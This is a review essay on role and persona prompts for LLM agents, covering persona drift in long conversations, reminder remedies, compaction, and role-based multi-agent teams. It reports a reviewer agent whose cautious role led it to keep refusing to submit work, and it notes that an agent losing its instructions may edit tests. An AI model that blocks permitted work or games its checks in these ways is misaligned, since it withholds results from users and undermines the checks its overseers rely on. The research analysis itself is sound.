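These games are much simpler than the work agents now do, with four kinds of action and no files to edit. The software clears the memory between stages, so no long record builds up that could weaken the personality's effect. The personalities are also learning styles rather than job titles, so the results may not apply to prompts like "You are a senior software engineer".

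Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested one personality on a more varied set of three kinds of work, though they used teams of agents, and their models date from 2024 and 2025. They told every agent that it was "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. The table shows results without and with this text. For coding and research, it gives the number of milestones reached.

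| Model | Coding | Research | Bargaining deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 40% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% in all conditions |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

In coding, disagreements rose from almost nothing to about half of what the agents said to each other in three of the four models, but only Grok-3 completed significantly fewer milestones. Keluskar and colleagues argue that strict rules constrain code however rudely the team discusses it, while research proposals have no similar protection. That is plausible, but the study used only five coding tasks, and the drops for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, though not significant, were 13% and 18%. In bargaining, telling an agent to be "uncooperative" is also close to telling it not to make a deal. The researchers found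 that such negative adjectives had larger effects than a more neutral description of the same trait.

### Consistent behavior is not success

A personality that failed every case in the same way could have a perfect consistency index, and a change in behavior between tasks is not necessarily a fault. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) found in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* that the same personality prompts had different effects in small talk, negotiation, group decisions and emotional support. They compare this to how people adapt to a situation.

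In the investigation games, the habits the stories encouraged were sometimes useful. Agents that read more in the IT game succeeded more often with all three models (correlations of 0.32 to 0.35). Agents that talked more in the disease game succeeded less often with GPT-4o (−0.29) but more often with Llama (0.18). If talking causes GPT-4o to fail there, a personality that reliably made it talk would make it more consistent but less successful. The correlation could also arise because stuck agents talk more.

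Agreement between repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. In the simulated hospital, all three runs of a case agreed 50% of the time without a personality and 90% of the time with the avoidant one. But the avoidant department head ordered more tests first in 95% of runs, regardless of the case. Bai and colleagues calculated that random decisions made at the same rates would agree 86% of the time.

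Evaluators need to check an agent's trajectories because its description of its own personality can differ from how it acts. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. The tasks were short questions without tools.

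Some habits persist across tasks, but they belong to the underlying model. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 27,803 agent runs by 80 models on 12 types of task in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. After adjusting for the task and the surrounding software, they found that 79 of 318 behavioral measures were stable and distinguished one model from another. One group of these measures reflects how often an agent states a plan and returns to it. Models that planned more also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38, or about 14% of the variance in success. Planning may not be the reason, because newer models also plan more and are more capable in other ways.

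## Does a role keep its effect over a long run?

In a real run, unlike in the investigation games, an agent's record keeps growing, so the role text at the top becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. Persona drift is the fading of an assigned role during a run. Researchers have found it in conversations of 8 to about 100 exchanges, with models released from 2023 to 2026. Nobody appears to have measured it for an assigned role in an agent that works for hours. The closest evidence comes from real coding sessions with thousands of steps, but it concerns the model's default manner rather than an assigned role.

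### A hundred rounds as Gaston or HAL 9000

*Persistent Personas?* is the longest test of assigned roles. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters. Each model held 102-round conversations as each of the eight fictional characters, and also with no role. In half of the conversations, an interviewer asked about the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user made everyday requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

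Holding a separate long conversation for every test question would have cost far too much, so the researchers reused these conversations. They cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, from 0 rounds to 102, and placed everything before the cut ahead of the same test questions. For the vampire Lestat, a model might receive the role text, the first 56 rounds of its own conversation as Lestat, and then a benchmark question. Only the history differs between two such tests, so it must cause any difference in the score. The longest history had about 110,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits.

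A judge model rated how well each reply fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character. When the user made everyday requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The two kinds of conversation still differed at equal token counts, so length alone can't explain the decline. A request for a shortbread recipe gives a model playing a vampire few chances to sound like the character, and each plain answer may then serve as an example for the next.

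Models playing a character gradually drifted back toward their ordinary behavior. At the start, answers in the role of Gaston, one of the characters, contained words like "Magnificent", while answers without a role contained phrases like "As an AI". After all 102 rounds, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%, so the role had weakened but not disappeared. Larger models stayed in character better. On questions about the character's own life and expertise, each step up in model size reduced the loss by about 18 points, although even the largest models got somewhat worse.

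### A fading role or a declining model?

Models also tend to get worse at some things as their context grows, with or without a role. Suppose a model with a role follows 30% of a test's instructions at the start and 26% after 100 rounds, while the same model without a role goes from 35% to 27%. Someone who tested only the first version would see a 4-point drop and blame the fading role. But the model without a role lost 8 points, so the cost of the role shrank from 5 points to 1. The comparison that isolates the role is

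> (late score − early score, with the role) − (late score − early score, without it)

which here is −4 − (−8), or +4.

Something similar happened on IFBench, a set of constraints checked by a program. In the conversations of everyday requests, average adherence declined steadily. The gap between role and no role also closed late in these conversations, because the baseline got worse and not because the characters got better at following instructions. The decline with a role is uncertain, since most changes from the starting level were not significant. In the interviews, adherence went up and down without a trend.

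On general requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary, role-playing models instead started below the baseline and caught up as the role faded. After everyday requests, quality rose at first and then fell, with and without a role. This evidence is much weaker than the IFBench result because a judge model compared the answers, and it agreed with a human rater on only 58% of a sample of 50, when chance agreement would be about 50%.

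As a role's effect fades, its drawbacks can fade along with its benefits. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that with no earlier conversation, role-playing models were more willing than the baseline to answer harmful requests, such as how to hurt someone as much as possible. As the conversations went on, refusals rose to the baseline level or above it.

### Early work on drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave each of two copies of a model its own system prompt and had them talk for eight rounds. At each round they replaced one message with a test question and used a program to score the answer. For example, a copy told "Always reply in French" was asked about London and scored on how French its answer was. Within the eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its own instructions and gradually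 adopted its partner's. Only one of the five categories of prompts described a character, so the result is mostly about instructions rather than personas.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, they measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt. That share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped each time the other speaker added a message. This pattern fits the drift but doesn't prove that lost attention caused it.

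In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes and filled in psychological questionnaires at three points. Larger models changed more. Without a persona, 23 of 40 traits stayed stable in Llama 3.1 8B and only 7 in the 405B version. With a persona, the number of stable traits in Llama 405B went from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the type of persona. A persona made little difference to GPT-4o, which went from 5 stable traits to 2 or 6. But Choi and colleagues counted a trait as stable when they found no significant change, and they ran half as many conversations for each type of persona as without one. Smaller samples make changes harder to detect, which could account for some of Llama's improvement.

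The result for model size seems to contradict *Persistent Personas?*, where larger models drifted less, but the two measured different things. Choi's small models often said that they were an AI and explained the theme in general terms, so they had no invented identity to drift from. The large ones made up a life story and then had to stay consistent with it. *Persistent Personas?* is more relevant to a developer who assigns a role.

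### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in models' default manner, in which an assistant typically disclaims having preferences. They collected 57 real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, the longest with 2,484 user messages. They copied the record at various points, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so that the test couldn't affect the session. The control was meaningless filler text of the same length.

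In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models moved away from that manner by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly after that. Its size is doubtful, since the main judge put the average change for Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.165 but other judges disagreed even about its direction. A later extension to newer models found a large change in Claude Opus 5 (1.20), a smaller one in Claude Fable 5.1, and almost none in GPT-6.

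Naming a favorite language doesn't make an agent worse at programming. When Ding and colleagues had three models continue the work with tools, the real coding history helped the models fill in their next tool call correctly, probably because it contained the right file names and error messages. The harm appeared outside tool use, where some older Claude models added explanations when they were supposed to answer with a single command.

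*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also gives some reason to expect less drift in technical work. It measured the internal activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the default persona shifted most in conversations about therapy and philosophy and generally stayed stable in coding conversations. Neither result shows how long "You are a senior software engineer" would keep its effect. That role is already close to how a coding assistant behaves by default, so the prompt may have little effect to lose.

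### Agents that take over their partner's role

An agent can also take on the role of whoever it is talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations in which one agent bought something, such as a hotel room or a car, from another. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the product, the customer began to talk like the seller. In one case, it proposed a package that the hotel's agent then accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates and GPT-5 the lowest. Models that reasoned before answering did this only slightly less often than those that didn't (33% against 38%).

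About 93% of the runs ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for swaps only in those runs. A benchmark that counted completed deals would therefore have scored all these failures as successes. This is the clearest case where losing a role could harm the work, because the customer's role determines whose interests the agent serves.

On average, the swap came at turn 7.6, and conversations with a swap lasted 9.6 turns, so the typical swap came near the end, when the two sides were settling the deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that attention to the role decays as the conversation grows. The stage of the deal may also matter, because customers and sellers say similar things when they are settling it, such as confirming dates and prices. A test with longer negotiations could show whether swaps depend on the number of turns or on the stage of the deal.

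### Does repeating the role help?

The obvious remedy is to repeat the role text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the symptoms visible in every block of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Reminders came at three fixed points in some conversations and, in others, whenever the score had moved too far from its starting level.

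| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role text, fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role text, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full role text worked somewhat better than a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona, and giving reminders at signs of drift had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. None of these methods stopped the decline, and the effect of each reminder was brief. With the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.8 points on average over blocks that followed the full role text and fell by 5.2 over the others. The software deleted each reminder after one reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed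 in the record.

The 87% figure for specific corrections is less impressive than it looks, partly because it leaves out the early drop before any reminder could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with corrections and 19.9 without, so corrections reduced the drop by about 61%. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the judges' ratings for each symptom, so it could tell the student to show the symptoms that the judges would look for next. The method is still useful to a developer who knows which behavior matters, but it works by giving instructions about behavior rather than restating an identity.

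Some of the decline may have happened even without drift. A student who has already described losing focus in class has less reason to mention it again 20 messages later, and the judges saw only the latest four messages. Leins and colleagues did not compare the simulated students with real ones, so it is hard to know how much a faithful portrayal would have declined.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt reduced drift, especially in later rounds, but it used up context and lowered accuracy on MMLU questions. In the buying and selling experiment, refreshing each agent's role every few turns disrupted the conversation. Making agents state their role in a separate field of every reply worked better and cut swaps to about 9% on average. That average excludes the Gemini models, which couldn't use the format reliably. One of them had the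 highest swap rate of any model, so comparing the 9% with the overall rates exaggerates the improvement. *SPASM* (2026) suggests changing the speaker labels in each agent's copy of the conversation so that the agent always sees its own messages marked as its own.

In the coding sessions, a reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model back to its default manner. But the reminder included the line "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically answers a question about the model's favorite language. On four tests of output format, the reminder did no better than a placebo that had the same structure but didn't mention the persona. Some of the benefit of repeating a role may come from any short interruption with instructions on how to answer.

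### Why the text has to stay in the prompt

A role could influence a long answer in two ways. The model might process the role once, before it starts writing, and carry the result forward. Or it might refer back to the role text for every word it writes, which is possible because it stores information about each earlier token. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested which of these happens, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

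Xu first isolated the role's contribution to the model's internal state *h*, the list of numbers it computes at a given layer and token:

> Δ_role = *h*(role, neutral task) − *h*(neutral person, neutral task)

Xu then had the model review a plan or design in eight roles, such as engineer or doctor, and subtracted Δ_role at one layer of the last token before the answer. If the model had carried the whole role forward through that point, the subtraction should have removed it. But words typical of the role, such as "redundancy" for the engineer, still appeared in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 without the subtraction. When Xu deleted the role text from the prompt, they appeared in only one.

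The reverse experiment failed too. Xu took the internal state from a prompt with the role and inserted it at the same point in a prompt without it. This closed only about 13% of the gap between the model's predictions for the next ten tokens under the two prompts. Xu concluded that the model keeps drawing on the role text throughout the answer.

The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The answers were only 80 tokens long, and Xu didn't test the effect of blocking only the model's access to the role text. He also based his list of typical words on the role descriptions, and a few appear there verbatim, so the model may sometimes have copied them.

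A fault in a real agent supports the same idea on a much larger model. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated why Paul, an always-on assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, had answered a greeting by talking about Paul as someone else. The software had sent Paul's role text only on the first turn of each session. On later turns the conversation history was intact, but the system prompt contained only the surrounding program's standard text. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault and varied what came before the user's message.

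| Role text | Preceding exchanges | Agent treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sent on every turn | 1 to 15 automatic status checks | 0 of 20 sessions |
| Sent on first turn only | 1 to 15 automatic status checks | 31 of 40 |
| Sent on first turn only | A personal conversation with Paul | 0 of 20 |
| Restored for the last message | Automatic status checks | 0 of 10 |

One status check did about as much damage as 15, so the length of the history was not the problem. The personal conversation shows that an agent can keep its role for a while without the original text, at least when the history is full of reminders of who the agent is.

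The loss of the role didn't always show in the agents' replies. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, all ten agents without the role text replied normally, but when asked who they were, all ten said Claude. The missing block of about 17,000 characters also contained instructions for the status checks and information about the messaging channel, so losing those could explain some of the confusion. Fraile Navarro found that restoring the block without its explicit note about the channel worked just as well, which makes the channel a less likely cause. The agents had no task to complete, so the experiment didn't test whether they would work worse as Claude than as Paul.

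### When an agent's history is summarized

Long-running agents eventually fill their context, and the software then replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. No experiment described here varied compaction while an agent had an assigned role, so its effect on roles can only be inferred.

Compaction doesn't change the role text if it is in the system prompt and the software sends it in full on every turn. The role text then makes up a larger share of a shorter context, so its influence might recover. But compaction also removes the agent's earlier messages. Losing them would weaken the role's influence if they were good examples of the role, and strengthen it if they had already drifted into the model's ordinary style.

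The risk is greater when the role is in the first user message or in a file that the agent read at the start. A summary might reduce three paragraphs about a cautious reviewer to "the assistant is reviewing code", or omit them. If Xu's explanation holds for larger models, losing that text would remove most of the role's effect, and a summary full of file names and test results would preserve it no better than Paul's status checks did.

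Ding and colleagues compared answers before and after 169 real compactions and found an average change of only −0.03 on their scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the models' default manner persists through compaction, but that manner comes from training and doesn't depend on any text in the prompt.

A developer can check for this problem by logging the exact request that the software sends after a compaction and looking for the role text in it. The check should also cover the task instructions, because a coding agent that loses the line "do not alter the tests" may start editing the tests, while losing the statement that it is a senior engineer may change little.

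## Do roles help when several agents share the work?

In a team of agents, role prompts also determine who plans, who writes the answer and who decides that the work is finished. The best-controlled experiment on such teams, from November 2026, compared a team of three agents with and without roles. Without roles, the team's first answers were no less accurate, and it later corrected more of its mistakes. Much of that difference arose because the reviewer in the team with roles often refused to submit an answer, so the team didn't find out that it was wrong. The tasks were mathematics and science problems that took at most 18 agent turns, with an evaluator that had the correct answers, so they were much shorter and better defined than the work agents now do.

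### Planner, executor and reviewer

A common team has three agents. The planner breaks the task into steps, the executor carries them out, and the reviewer critiques the result and approves it or sends it back. The same model often plays all three roles, with a different prompt for each.

A reviewer's prompt might read:

> You are a careful code reviewer. Approve a change only when you are sure that it is correct.

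The first sentence is an ordinary role line. The second gives the reviewer a veto, because nothing leaves the team without its approval. Similarly, telling a planner not to write code removes a permission it would otherwise have. Deleting the whole prompt removes the role label and also changes which agent makes the decisions, and either change could alter the results.

### Simulated software companies

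Two well-known systems from 2023 organized agents like the staff of a software company, and both papers reported that roles helped. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) had a product manager write requirements, an architect design the program, a project manager assign the work and an engineer write the code. They then removed some of these agents and averaged the results over two programming tasks. People rated each program from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed.

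| Agents | Rating | Corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

Deleting a role also removed an agent, its model calls and the document it would have written, so the lone engineer had no requirements list or design to work from. A single engineer told to write those documents first might have done just as well, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this, and their comparison covered only two tasks.

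*ChatDev* (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of roles by removing them from the agents' system prompts while keeping the agents. This hurt performance more than removing any phase of the work did. However, one role, "careful reviewer for bug detection", also stated the reviewer's job. Without it, the feedback became general and the programmer made few changes, perhaps because the reviewer was no longer told to look for bugs.

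### The same team with and without roles

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) kept much more constant. One model played all three agents, which took turns in a fixed order. If the third agent approved, the software submitted the team's latest answer to an evaluator, another model that could see the reference solution. The run ended if the answer passed; otherwise, the evaluator sent back a hint and the team started another cycle. If the third agent withheld approval, the next cycle began with no outside information. A run lasted at most six cycles, and a team that had never submitted by then received a single grade on its final answer.

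The researchers compared three versions of this team:

- **With roles.** The planner had orders not to calculate or to state a final answer. The reviewer was to approve only complete answers of the right form, and to send the work back in any cycle that followed a fail.
- **Without roles.** All three agents received the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each had to give its current best answer and indicate whether it was ready to submit.
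- **With roles enforced by message format.** The planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer. The executor saw only the finished plan and the problem, and the reviewer could accept the executor's answer but not write its own.

All versions used the same number and order of agents, limit on model calls, evaluator and output settings. In the first two versions, the agents could also read the same messages. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b each attempted 1,600 competition problems from Omni-MATH and 574 college science problems from SciBench. Llama-3.3-70B attempted 400 of the Omni-MATH problems.

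### Who answered first, and how well

On Omni-MATH, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles and at least 85% without them. Most of the change came from the planner, which was explicitly told not to answer in the version with roles and explicitly asked to answer in the version without them, so this result mainly reflects the instructions. The role-free planner and executor also calculated many of the same numbers. This is a better sign that the division of labor had broken down, because the executor was redoing the planner's work.

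The duplication didn't make first answers worse. Gemma's were right 80.2% of the time in both versions, and Llama's were right 30.8% with roles and 31.6% without. Gpt-oss improved from 71.3% with roles to 76.3% without. Yang and colleagues suggest that its answers vary between attempts, so three attempts gave it more chances to be right, but they didn't test this. On the science problems, removing roles changed first-answer accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

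This fits the studies that found no effect from expert personas on single answers. When one model fills every role, the planner is as good at mathematics as the executor, so keeping the planner from solving the problem adds no skill to the team.

### Recovery after a wrong answer

The teams differed much more once their first answer had failed. In all five combinations of model and benchmark, the role-free team eventually solved a larger share of the problems it had first got wrong. With Gemma on Omni-MATH, that share was 60.9%, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. Those percentages cover slightly different problems because the teams didn't fail on exactly the same ones. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the role-free team eventually solved 89 that the team with roles did not, and the team with roles solved 4 that the role-free team did not. Final accuracy was 92.1%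 without roles and 84.6% with them.

The gap was smaller in science, where Gemma recovered 41.9% without roles and 25.4% with them. In a second run of the team without roles, the paired difference in science was no longer quite significant (p = .052).

The submission logs point to the reviewer. The table covers problems where the first graded answer was wrong. Its last column excludes cycles before the first submission and cycles where the reviewer's prompt forbade approval.

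| Model and benchmark | Submissions per problem, roles / no roles | Never submitted, roles | Approval rate when free to approve, roles / no roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Omni-MATH | 1.27 / 3.20 | 27% | 25% / 96% |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 / 3.53 | 11% | 53% / 68% |
| Llama, Omni-MATH | 0.32 / 2.71 | 74% | 1% / 82% |
| Gemma, SciBench | 1.95 / 3.62 | 3% | 35% / 99% |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 / 3.95 | 1% | 67% / 78% |

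On Omni-MATH, the rule against approving after a fail accounted for only 19% of the Gemma reviewer's refusals. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. An agent told to criticize probably looks for flaws, as Yang and colleagues suggest, and keeps finding reasons to wait.

Each refusal left the team without a verdict or a hint. To see how much these mattered, the researchers ran a role-free team that never saw the evaluator's feedback. With Gemma, this team recovered only 5.1% of its failures on Omni-MATH and usually repeated its first answer. Adding the feedback to an otherwise identical prompt raised recovery to 60.9%.

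That variant also shows how such a test can mislead. The team with roles received the feedback through a slot in its role prompts. An experimenter who deleted those prompts without supplying the feedback another way would have compared 22.2% with 5.1% and concluded that roles made recovery four times as likely.

### Taking away the veto

If the reviewer's refusals caused the gap, overruling them should close it. Yang and colleagues tested this with Gemma on 400 of the Omni-MATH problems. They kept every role prompt but had the software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. Recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The role-free team's recovery rate on the same problems was 54.9%, not significantly different from the rate with forced submission.

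This is good evidence that the veto caused most of the harm, at least for Gemma. It doesn't show that both kinds of team learn equally well from each verdict, because the team with forced submission received 4.2 verdicts per failed problem and the role-free team received 3.3.

To compare the teams at equal numbers of verdicts, the researchers cut off each role-free run once it had received as many as the team with roles had on that problem. The team with roles then recovered 0.9 points more (95% interval −1.4 to 3.3). But about half of the 998 pairs were certain to tie because the team with roles had received only one verdict, so the shortened role-free run ended at its first wrong answer and couldn't recover. Without those pairs, the difference is 1.8 points (−2.9 to 6.5).

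A scoring fault also affected about 20 of the pairs. In these, the team with roles ended the run with a correct answer but got no credit, because the software graded the last answer the team had submitted. If these count as recoveries, the team with roles leads by 2.9 points (0.4 to 5.4). Roles may therefore have helped the team use each verdict slightly better, but hurt it far more by reducing the number of verdicts.

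### What the researchers had planned

Yang and colleagues specified five analyses in writing before collecting the data from these experiments. In the primary analysis, they tested whether enforcing roles through message formats affected accuracy differently in the three models, and found no significant difference. They added the main comparison, in which both teams could get feedback, after freezing the original data. They wrote down its design and primary analysis before running it, but they class the results as exploratory. The forced-submission test was also exploratory and used one model in one run. They devised the comparison at equal numbers of verdicts after the fact.

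Chance is very unlikely to explain a split of 89 to 4. The fact that the analysis was exploratory matters more for whether the result generalizes, because the researchers tested only one reviewer prompt. A reviewer told to submit whenever it had no specific objection might behave quite differently.

Enforcing the roles had mixed effects. It stopped the planner from stating answers, though not from working them out, and the reviewer approved more often. Llama's recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, while the other two models had smaller gains that were not significant. However, 8% to 17% of runs never finished, because the agents kept breaking the message format until they ran out of retries. When those runs were counted as failures, as planned, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Gemma and didn't change significantly for the others. Leaving them out would have produced a significant gain in every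 model, but it would also have hidden the failures that the strict format caused.

### An evaluator that knows the answer

The recovery results depend on an evaluator that is seldom available in real work. It checked each answer against the reference solution and could see that solution when it wrote hints. At most 2.3% of the failing verdicts contained the answer word for word, and excluding the Gemma runs on Omni-MATH where this happened hardly changed the results, but nobody checked for hints that gave away part of the answer. The run also ended once an answer passed, so a team could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under these rules a wrong submission did almost no harm, so submitting every time was close to the best policy.

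Coding agents with a good test suite are in a similar position. But a reviewer's veto could be valuable for an agent that sends refunds or changes a live database, because its mistakes take effect at once. Gemma's team with roles gave wrong first answers to 316 Omni-MATH problems and never submitted an answer to 84 of them. If it submitted all 1,284 of its correct first answers, about 85% of its first submissions were right, compared with 80% of its first answers overall. The benefit was smaller if it also held back some correct answers. A developer would have to weigh a gain of at most 5 points against the delay and the lost feedback.

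The runs were also too short to show how persona drift would affect a reviewer over hundreds of steps. The reviewer might become less strict, or its earlier refusals in the record might lead it to keep refusing.

### How often agents ignore their roles

The Gemma reviewer's caution was consistent with its role, but agents can also fail by disobeying their roles. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, into 14 types. Disobeying the role specification made up only 1.5% of the failures in 1,642 records of runs. In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 records, the figure was 0.5%, compared with 17% for repeating steps and 11% for disobeying the task's requirements.

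These are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how often an agent with a role departs from that role. A model did most of the labeling, and its labels matched those of human experts well overall, but for a failure type this rare, a few wrong labels could change the figure a lot. The records also come from older models such as GPT-4o.

In one of their examples, the ChatDev agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive, who was supposed to have the last word. Correcting this raised task success by 9.4 percentage points, though the size of that gain is uncertain because it amounts to only a few more programs in a small test set. The fix changed who could end a discussion without changing the expertise each agent claimed.

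### One agent with the same budget

A team makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better only because it does more work. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tried to separate the effect of team structure from the effect of extra calls, using a small model with 7 billion parameters. They used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Both searches had the same limit on total model calls.

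On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the team completed 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. Based on the 16 tasks that only one of them completed, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points in the single agent's favor to 7 in the team's. The comparison favored the team, which made 1.8 times as many calls per task in this final test. On WebShop, the simulated store, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, also not a significant difference.

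The final prompts for the planner and the critic had no added text, and only the executor's prompt improved. The other two roles may have had nothing to contribute, but the team also used up its calls faster, so the search could try fewer prompts, and a small model may plan poorly whatever its prompt contains. The result is therefore weak evidence about a team of current models with carefully written roles.

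Yang and colleagues also compared their team with roles to a single agent under the same limit on calls, using single-agent runs from an earlier experiment. Gemma's team was 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma alone. The gpt-oss team was 1.3 points more accurate than gpt-oss alone, but this difference was not significant.

Some tests of complete systems have found benefits, though without equal budgets. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1, in *Do More Agents Help?*. Five of the six were less accurate overall than the single agent, by 2 to 9 points. But ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer, followed the constraints in IFEval 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the single agent. ChatEval also used more than four times as many tokens across the ten benchmarks, and it scored only 4% on a set of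 competition mathematics problems, compared with 49% for the single agent.

On GAIA, a separate set of 165 tasks that involve searching for information and reading files, a system called Jarvis completed 47%, compared with 38% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Jarvis divides its work into planning, choosing tools, carrying out the steps and writing the response. Its performance is the most encouraging result here for agents with tools, but it comes from one run, Jarvis was the best of six systems, and the systems differ in many ways besides their roles.

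Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an argument for when a team could win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team's members write from *C* and pass on. Because the messages contain nothing about *Y* that wasn't already in *C*,

> *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. Real models are not ideal readers, and they miss things in long, cluttered records. A short message from a colleague that picks out the important facts might then be more useful than the full record.

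Their experiments gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. One team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. With 500 tokens to share, it averaged 36.5% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 39.0% for a single agent. The team did better at 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning in either setup. The questions were short, so they don't test the case where the argument favors a team, which is when one agent's record has grown too long for it to use well.

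## Is it the role that matters, or the instructions and length that come with it?

Role prompts often include instructions as well as a role. They also make the prompt longer and tend to make the answers longer. Experiments that separate these factors have found little benefit from a job title alone. Instructions have had much larger effects, but only when they contained information the model didn't already have. The evidence is thin. Most of it comes from models released in 2024 and 2025 that wrote a single answer or program, and the one experiment with long coding tasks didn't vary the role.

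### Five explanations for one improvement

Suppose a coding agent does better with this prompt than without it:

> You are a senior software engineer with 15 years of experience. You test unusual inputs before you call anything finished, and you explain your decisions to colleagues.

At least five things could have caused the improvement, alone or together.

| Explanation | What would have made the difference |
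|---|---|
| Identity | The claim that the model is a senior engineer |
| Instructions | The remark about testing unusual inputs, which works as an order |
| Prompt length | 27 more words before the task, whatever their content |
| Placement | The text's position in the system prompt rather than the user's message |
| Answer length | Longer output, with more room to work through the problem or to impress a judge |

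Prompt length is a confound. The developer sets it before the model writes anything, and could add 27 words without adding a role. An experimenter can therefore control for length by comparing the role prompt with a placebo prompt of the same length.

Answer length is a mediator, because the role itself can change it. In the simplest case,

> total effect = direct effect + (added length × effect of length)

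If a role directly raises a quality score by 0.3 and also makes answers 200 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.2, the total effect is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.7. Adjusting for answer length leaves 0.3. A developer who adds the role gains 0.7, while one who only asks for answers 200 words longer gains 0.4. When an effect remains after the adjustment, as the loss in instruction adherence did for Ji and colleagues, longer answers are probably not the cause.

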